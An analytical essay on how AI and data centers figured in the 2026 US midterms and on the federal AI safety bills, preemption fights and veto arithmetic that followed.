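Few voters chose AI when pollsters made them pick a single issue. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Was this the AI election?*, cite an October New York Times/Siena poll in which less than 0.5% of voters named AI or data centers as most important to their vote, against 22% for the economy. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 3% called AI the most important problem facing the country. Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, reports that Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, found AI last among the issues that drove votes, at 1%. These results are consistent with the Blue Rose survey from earlier in the year, in which AI ranked 29th of 39 issues.

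The wording of the question explains much of the gap between 56% and 1%. In late October, the survey firm TrueDot.ai randomly split 1,952 registered voters into two groups. It asked one group how much candidates' positions on data centers had influenced their vote, and 57% answered "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other group whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and asked the follow-up question only of those who said yes. In that group, 33% of all respondents said data centers had influenced their vote. OpenAI paid for the survey and would presumably have preferred the lower number, but because the firm assigned people at random, the 24-point difference is hard to attribute to anything except the wording.

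In *AISN #85*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) call the results a success for advocates of AI regulation. But they consider it unclear how strongly AI affected the races for Congress, and they point out that more voters cited other issues. The Center had co-sponsored SB 1047, so it had reason to claim a larger effect.

Carson reasonably objects to ranking issues this way, arguing that politicians win by "stitching together intense voters", who may be few. Gun safety and abortion have never been among most voters' top five issues either, as Hashim and colleagues note, yet single-issue voters on those subjects can swing elections. AI also placed above crime and gun policy in the Times/Siena poll of battleground states, even though almost nobody voted on it in 2024. The polls don't show whether the few voters who put AI first were worried about losing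 control of it or about their electricity bills.

### What the advertisements said

Candidates talked about AI fairly often, but seldom about catastrophic risk. Hashim and colleagues report that technology and AI ranked sixth among topics by Democratic ad spending, just behind foreign policy. The party's House campaign committee posts suggested messages online for friendly outside groups, and these mentioned AI and data centers in almost half of the key battleground races. The messages focused on Republicans who had voted for tax breaks for data center developers. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) quotes an analysis that found Democrats running ads against technology companies or data centers in more than 130 races for Congress and governor.

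One exception was an ad in Montana that featured Paul Christiano, a safety researcher, warning that AI might cause human extinction. In 2024, opponents of SB 1047 had treated that belief as a reason to ignore the people who held it. One ad can't establish that the message works, but the campaign that ran it did not expect the warning to lose votes.

The industry's side also tried partisan messaging. In Kansas, Alliance for a Better Future ran an ad for Senator Roger Marshall that praised AI and named Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez as the kind of politicians who would regulate it "for their benefit", according to White. Critics of the state campaigns had feared something close to this, an appeal to Republicans to distrust AI rules because of who wanted them. Marshall lost, but AI groups had spent only $81,000 on the race, far too little to test the argument.

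Few voters would have learned from such ads where a candidate stood on safety plans or incident reports, so few could have voted on that basis. This is probably the main reason the election results are such weak evidence about support for the policies in the state laws.

### Data centers

Voters were much clearer about data centers. On the same day, local ballots in ten states included 41 measures to restrict or allow them, and the side opposed to development won 40. Voters approved 27 restrictions or statements of opposition and rejected 13 proposals that would have helped construction. The average margin was 49 points, according to Fortune (2026). Lundry's own tracker lists 47 measures, 46 of them defeats for data centers. The one exception in both counts was Harwood, North Dakota, where about three-quarters of 430 voters rejected a rule requiring an independent review of large industrial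 projects.

Voters in Wilmington, Ohio, overturned the rezoning of about 546 acres with roughly 80% of the vote, even though the developer's deal had reportedly collapsed months earlier.

Republicans were part of these majorities. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, said at a Newsweek event that there was not much difference between Democratic and Republican areas in the places that passed restrictions. CBS's exit poll, which Lundry also covers, found that 87% of Democrats and 62% of Republicans opposed a data center in their own community. Most of those Republicans still voted for Republican candidates, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026).

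Opposition to data centers is a poor guide to opinion on catastrophic risk. When TrueDot asked voters what worried them about data centers, higher electricity bills came first at 23%. Harms from AI, which could include lost jobs and fake videos as well as biological weapons, tied with strain on the power grid at 15%. Buchanan's focus groups described data centers as "soulless" buildings where nobody works. Lundry thinks that the elections were about affordability and that data centers were the part of the problem voters could see and vote against.

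Persily thought that AI executives' public warnings about job losses and other risks had added to the anxiety that people directed at data centers. But someone who votes against a data center because of a warning about jobs has not endorsed an AI safety law. *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (Gardner, 2026), an analysis for the libertarian Cato Institute, treats three matters separately: AI's role in the campaign, the ballot questions and voters' decisions, and the effect on policy debates. This separation is sensible because the industry lost badly on the ballot questions, while AI's effect on the races for Congress is doubtful.

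It is also disputed whether data centers helped Democrats win. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) notes that the Democrats who took the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia had all campaigned against data centers. *It was a data center election after all* (2026), from the libertarian magazine Reason, agrees that the issue mattered but concedes that Democrats who featured it in their ads tended to do worse than those who didn't. Reason attributes this to Republicans also turning against data centers, which meant Democrats could no longer stand out by opposing them. There is some evidence for this. Greg Abbott, the defeated Republican governor of Texas, had grown more skeptical of data centers before the vote, and a super PAC backed by President Trump attacked Democrats over their own links to the industry. Another possible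 explanation is that Democrats in difficult races were more likely to campaign on the issue.

### Allies with other aims

The wider anger at AI gave safety advocates many potential allies. The Future of Life Institute claimed them two days after the vote, when it responded to the Senate results by declaring that "the pro-human movement is winning" (Kleinman, 2026, in *Statement*). The term "pro-human" is broad enough to include someone who fears extinction, a parent worried about chatbots, an actor worried about work and an Ohio farmer who dislikes the new building next door.

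The populists and the advocates of laws on catastrophic risk agree more about the industry than about the danger. In Gage's summary, the populists think the problem is who controls AI, "not the technology". The advocates think a sufficiently capable model could be dangerous whoever owned it, even a company with good intentions. The populists also want to make AI money "politically toxic", in the words of Guardrails Alliance. If they succeed, that will be a problem for Public First, whose largest known corporate donor is a frontier developer.

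AI safety advocates and opponents of data centers want different policies. A town's ban on data centers may slow the industry a little, which some people worried about catastrophe would welcome, but it does not make any company test its models. In *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) identify several camps among Democrats after the victory. A party insider told them there was no plan, only factions fighting one another. Progressives favor construction moratoriums and protections for workers, and business-friendly members prefer milder versions of both. Others want to start with widely supported steps, such as disclosure rules like California's and New York's. Only one camp has formed around the demands of the AI safety lobby, which include independent audits of frontier models and limits on chip exports.

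After the fight over SB 1047, Dean Ball warned that such alliances would turn AI safety into a left-wing cause. By November 2026 there were far more allies, including many Republicans, at least in local votes on data centers. Ball's warning therefore looks too narrow, though it still applies to the groups with money. The populists openly want Democrats to be the party that stands up to the AI industry, while Public First wants both parties to take up the issue.

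Early signs suggest that the populists' version is catching on. A Hart Research poll gave Democrats a 21-point advantage among battleground voters on AI data centers, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026). Climate Power, which released the poll, campaigns against Republicans on energy and benefits from such a finding. As recently as September, the AP-NORC poll had found voters almost evenly divided over which party to trust on AI.

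Politico gave the safety movement the most credit. The link to Yahoo's copy of its postelection article reads "AI doomers won 2026". According to Gage, the article's main evidence is the 56% in the exit poll and the eleven defeated targets, neither of which has much to do with people who expect AI to cause a catastrophe. Even if the credit was undeserved, the insult from 2024 now described the supposed winners of an election, so it may have lost some of its power to embarrass politicians.

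The results may also widen the gap between the parties in Congress without any member changing position. Public First was trying to elect Republicans who would support AI safety rules alongside Democrats. Four of those Republicans lost, and Democrats won the seats they were contesting.

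## Federal bills before and after the midterms

The state campaigns' influence is clearer in federal bills than in election results. The main proposals in Congress in 2026 took definitions and duties from the state laws, and the debate over the earliest proposal was largely about whether to preserve those laws. Three Republicans sponsored that proposal, but by December the three leading bills had one Republican sponsor between them.

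### The Great American AI Act

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act for public comment. Republicans Scott Franklin of Florida and Erin Houchin of Indiana joined them, as did Democrats Scott Peters of California and Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia. According to the law firm DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the draft built on the work of the bipartisan House task force, which Obernolte had co-chaired.

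The draft bill described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) would impose safety duties close to those in California's SB 53. Companies above the same revenue cutoff would have to publish safety plans that also cover models they use internally. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day. Eight months after Newsom signed SB 53, three Republicans in Congress had put their names to the draft, which defines a catastrophe in nearly the same way.

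In return, the draft would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, though states could still have regulated how people use AI. A question-and-answer sheet from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) gives an example of a law that would be overridden, a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data. That law has no size threshold, so it covers startups and free open-source projects as well as large companies. The frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois would have been "federalized", meaning that federal standards would replace them and state attorneys general could enforce the new standards. Roll Call notes that the bill itself does not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it.

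Democrats and safety groups were among the quickest to object. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours. Ted Lieu, one of the House Democratic leaders, called it "not something that would work" because it left too much out, according to 860 AM The Answer's *Proposal to regulate AI development at federal level gets chilly reception*. Brad Carson, who runs Public First and the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), said preempting the states would be a "generational mistake" that turned a floor into a ceiling. ARI had started running ads in Massachusetts that week to pressure Trahan. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the draft's bipartisanship and its attention to loss of control, but also opposed the preemption.

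Other opponents had different reasons. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* mentions industry and labor groups, and Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) describes a White House skeptical of any strict requirements on companies. No one is quoted in this coverage as objecting that the draft was Californian or the work of doomers.

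The state campaigns did complicate the negotiations in a way their critics had not predicted. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, judged the draft the best federal safety framework for frontier AI yet proposed, but "net-negative as written" because it overrode so many state laws. In 2024 advocates might have welcomed the same text, because they had no state laws on frontier developers to protect. By June 2026 they had two such laws in force or due to take effect and a third awaiting a signature in Illinois, so a federal bill had to be better than those laws to be worth supporting.

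Those laws also gave some Republicans a reason to negotiate. When Obernolte and Franklin promoted a later version, they presented uniform national standards as a way to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). But Bullock traces much of Washington's new interest in AI risk to Anthropic's April announcement of its Mythos model, which had hacking abilities that no earlier model had matched. State campaigns had not changed the views of Trump administration officials, who had spent months dismissing the national security risks, but Bullock thinks the shift after the announcement was most noticeable among them.

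### From one bill to three

On July 23 the same six members turned part of the draft into a bill, the FRONTIER Act (Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting). *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on LessWrong, calls it the "frontier-oversight core" of the June draft and notes that seven weeks is fast for Congress. The bill would require more of larger developers, including independent audits for the largest. It would also let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a developer's activities if a catastrophe seemed imminent, according to a summary by Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office.

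The pro-AI Alliance for a Better Future called the FRONTIER Act "a serious step forward" in a statement carried by Capitol Releases. Part of the industry's political operation would evidently accept audits and incident reports, at least when they came with national standards.

That day Lieu also introduced the AI Kill Switch Act with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. The bill would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). SB 1047 contained a similar duty. Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* that Brett Guthrie, the Republican chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said in October that he supported a kill switch for models that "go rogue". SB 1047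 does not seem to have made the idea too Democratic for Moran or Guthrie to support.

Safety groups were asking for more by then. On September 16, ARI (2026) and more than a dozen other organizations wrote to the leaders of both parties in the Senate to call for binding standards set by the government, mandatory independent evaluations, and a federal floor that states could build on. The letter described "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity", a belief that had gotten people called doomers in 2024. Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and the conservative Institute for Family Studies all signed it. Their willingness to be associated with that claim suggests that much of the stigma from 2024 had worn off, at least among mainstream organizations.

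Congress was slower. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce a bill within a week. A month later, Hashim and Irwin wrote that a reported bill from John Thune, the Republican leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, still looked far from a deal.

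Democrats released stronger proposals after the elections. The table below compares the three main ones, based on *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) and the op-ed *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (Trahan, 2026).

| | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act, draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead sponsors | Lori Trahan, Democrat | Adam Schiff, Democrat | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, Democrats; Celeste Maloy, Republican |
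| Who evaluates models | Independent organizations | Independent organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Dangerous models | Government can pause a model if the developer doesn't reduce the risk enough | No release without approval | Commerce secretary can block a release |
| Stronger state laws | Stay in force | Stay in force | Stay in force |

Trahan's revised bill is the mildest and sets no binding federal safety standards, but it is stricter than the July version. It would give independent evaluators access inside the largest companies and require developers to report near misses as well as incidents. Trahan writes that the July bill "once felt like the best we could hope for" under Republican control and is now only a starting point.

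Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licensing system. The SAFE AI Act draft goes further in most other respects and is much stricter than any of the state laws. Models would have to meet government standards, and developers would be liable for unintended harm their models do to outsiders. The government could also limit how fast a company's models improve and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that the draft could in effect ban fully automated AI research, in which AI systems build their successors with little human involvement.

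All three bills leave stronger state laws alone. Hashim and colleagues call this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". It is a considerable gain for the state campaigns, since in 2025 the House had passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the Senate then removed. Jacobs describes the SAFE AI Act as "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the same distinction Carson had drawn in June. Trahan has changed her position too. She now writes that the 2025 moratorium would have "erased" the laws in California, New York and Illinois, although her own June draft would have replaced them for three years. She would presumably defend the draft by saying that it put something in their place.

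### Where the Republicans went

The original FRONTIER Act had three Republican sponsors. The revised one has none so far, though Trahan says she is still talking to Obernolte. The revised bill is stricter and no longer protects companies from stronger state laws, so a Republican who joined in July to get one national standard had good reason to leave. These changes could explain the loss of sponsors, even if critics of the state campaigns might blame partisanship.

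A proposal from Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican who sank the 2025 moratorium, suggests that this was the sticking point. She accepts most of what SB 53 requires but objects to California requiring it. According to a summary by her office, the proposal would require large frontier developers to write plans for catastrophic risk, publish reports on their models and report regularly to the Department of Homeland Security. The same section would override state laws on how those developers manage catastrophic risk.

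That is some evidence of an unusual partisan cost. The state campaigns may have made some of these Republicans want to take the subject away from the states, though the campaigns do not seem to have turned them against safety plans. The cause could also just be businesses' usual preference for one set of rules, which Blackburn had resisted in 2025.

Maloy does not fit this explanation. She is a Republican from Utah, where the White House had stopped a much weaker bill earlier in the year, and she supports the strictest of the three federal proposals. She says the proposal "leaves room for Utah and other states to set safeguards of their own." One member is very weak evidence about a party. Still, counting Moran, at least five House Republicans from California, Florida, Indiana, Texas and Utah sponsored a bill or draft on catastrophic risk in 2026.

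### Sixty votes and a signature

Bills that have not passed expire when a new Congress meets, so the sponsors will have to start again in January 2027. If every Democrat in the new Congress supports a bill and every member votes, the numbers are:

| Step | Votes needed | Democrats | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 260 | None |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 of 44 |
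| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 of 44 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 260 | 30 of 175 |

A party label can do little harm to a bill in the House, where Democrats can lose 42 of their members and still pass it. They will also control the committees, so Ted Cruz, who led the Senate push for the 2025 moratorium, will no longer chair the Senate Commerce Committee.

Even in the Senate, a bill could still pass if the label put off nine out of ten Republicans, because the remaining four would be enough. Finding those four is difficult in practice because Democrats won many of the competitive seats, leaving mostly Republicans from safe states, who have more to fear from a primary challenger than from a Democrat. Preemption may be less useful to those senators than it was to Obernolte. The Institute for Family Studies survey suggests that leaving state laws alone might even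 help a bill in their states.

(Democrats could also abolish the 60-vote rule with a simple majority, as both parties have already done for judges. That would remove the need for the four Republicans but not for the president.)

A partisan label would do the most damage once a bill reached the president. To override a veto, a quarter of Republican senators and about a sixth of House Republicans (30 members) would have to side with Democrats against their own president, on an issue that several Democratic presidential hopefuls are already using against him. Five House Republicans have sponsored AI legislation, and they may not all return in January. Congress overrode only one of Trump's ten first-term vetoes, on the annual defense bill, which members of both parties are reluctant to let fail. Attaching AI rules to a bill like that would be one way to reduce the risk of a veto, and Republicans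 tried the same approach in 2025 with preemption of state AI laws.

So the federal effect of the state campaigns depends heavily on whether Trump would sign a law that Democrats wrote.

### What Trump has said and done

Trump's statements on AI in the fall of 2026 were mixed. On September 14, he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). In early November, he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). On November 19, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer published their outline the same day. Trahan also released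 a summary of her revised bill that day, according to Targeted News Service.

The administration's actions changed more than Trump's language did. On September 29 the White House published its Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement with AI companies. (Trump has ordered federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence.") *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026) describes an agreement based on company-run safeguards, external audits and oversight by company boards. The accord created no regulator but left room for later legislation. The industry had a large part in writing its own commitments, since Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had started the discussions and circulated some of the language.

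The White House has since backed them with some pressure. Its new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, gave frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. Hashim and colleagues say Schiff's licensing bill would in effect formalize how the administration already handles new models. If that is accurate, Trump objects to writing into law a power his officials already use informally. One possible practical reason is that an informal arrangement lets him decide case by case, while a law would bind him and his successors.

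Two days after the midterms, Sean Spicer, Trump's first White House press secretary, proposed putting the accord into law as the way for Republicans to win the AI issue by 2028 (Spicer 2026, *Republicans lost the AI argument in 2026*). The premise is doubtful, since few voters chose a candidate because of AI, but politicians may act on it anyway. In an op-ed in early December, Moran similarly urged Republicans to answer voters' worries with safeguards that still let the country move fast.

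Spicer's proposed bill, based on the accord, would carry Trump's name and vocabulary, so a Republican could vote for it without seeming to follow Newsom. Its audits would resemble those in the Illinois law and the first FRONTIER Act. But the accord, as Franzen describes it, would not let the government stop a dangerous model. Republicans would probably ask for preemption, since both Obernolte and Blackburn did. Advocates might then face the choice they disliked in June, between a modest federal law and the state laws they already have.

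### Sacks and the Amodei plan

In November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined federal legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He wanted mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside AI companies, and a government power to block risky training. He also wanted companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). Sacks had said the same about Anthropic and SB 53 a year earlier.

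The accusation that Anthropic is scheming against its rivals is a little stronger this time. Outside evaluators and approval for training could make it harder for a new company to catch up, and a large developer with good connections in Washington would probably cope best. But the waiting period would apply first to whichever company had the strongest model, which has often been Anthropic. The heads of rivals OpenAI and Google DeepMind, along with Elon Musk, had also supported Amodei's call for a slowdown in September, though they did not necessarily agree to the details in November.

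Sacks's remark could still hurt the federal bills. Trahan's bill and the SAFE AI Act would both put evaluators inside AI companies, as Amodei proposed, so opponents can describe them as Anthropic's bills whether or not the company helped write them. Unlike SB 53, a federal bill needs Republican votes, and Sacks is one of the people Republicans listen to on AI.

### Forecasts for 2027

Hashim was very optimistic the morning after the elections and predicted that a law stronger than the first FRONTIER Act would pass in the first few months of 2027. His forecast rests partly on the size of the Democratic majorities, which is a solid basis. It also assumes that defeated Republicans would become more willing to defy Trump and less afraid of industry super PACs. That is plausible, but the only evidence for it at that point was the recriminations that morning.

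The weakest part of Hashim's forecast is about Trump. Hashim thought the president might dismiss the advisers who had given him bad advice, and then sign a bill that would have been unthinkable a year earlier. He also expected AI companies to soften their opposition, which would make signing easier. In the following weeks, Trump said he opposed any robust regulation, and Sacks was still arguing against safety rules. Neither fact rules out a change of mind by spring, since Trump had already moved from talk of a "hoax" to talk of guardrails in less than two months.

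Two days after Hashim's article, Irwin and colleagues, including Hashim, predicted that Democrats would likely split over AI, noting that the party had won with many different kinds of candidates and little agreement on policy. Each Democratic senator who votes against a bill has to be replaced by another Republican, so if five Democrats found the SAFE AI Act too strict, it would need nine Republican votes instead of four.

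Democrats also have a reason to hold out. Several of their likely presidential candidates are campaigning on Trump's failure to regulate AI, and a law he signed would weaken that argument. Trahan seems aware of the temptation, because she insists in her op-ed that the risks "are not waiting for the next election". She bases her hopes on an "emerging bipartisan consensus on catastrophic risk". The Republicans who sponsored bills in 2026 give her some grounds for that, but the op-ed's headline describes Democrats as the ones ready to write the rules, which does little to invite Republican support.

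A federal law requiring published safety plans, incident reports and audits therefore looks more likely in 2027 than one that lets the government license models or limit their growth. Republicans have already sponsored the first kind of rule, and the White House is demanding part of it by the end of December. A law allowing licensing or growth limits would need either a much larger change in Trump's position or 41 Republicans across the two chambers willing to override his veto. Even if Congress passed the SAFE AI Act in March 2027, most of its provisions would not take effect until September 2028, 18 months later and a few weeks before the next presidential election.
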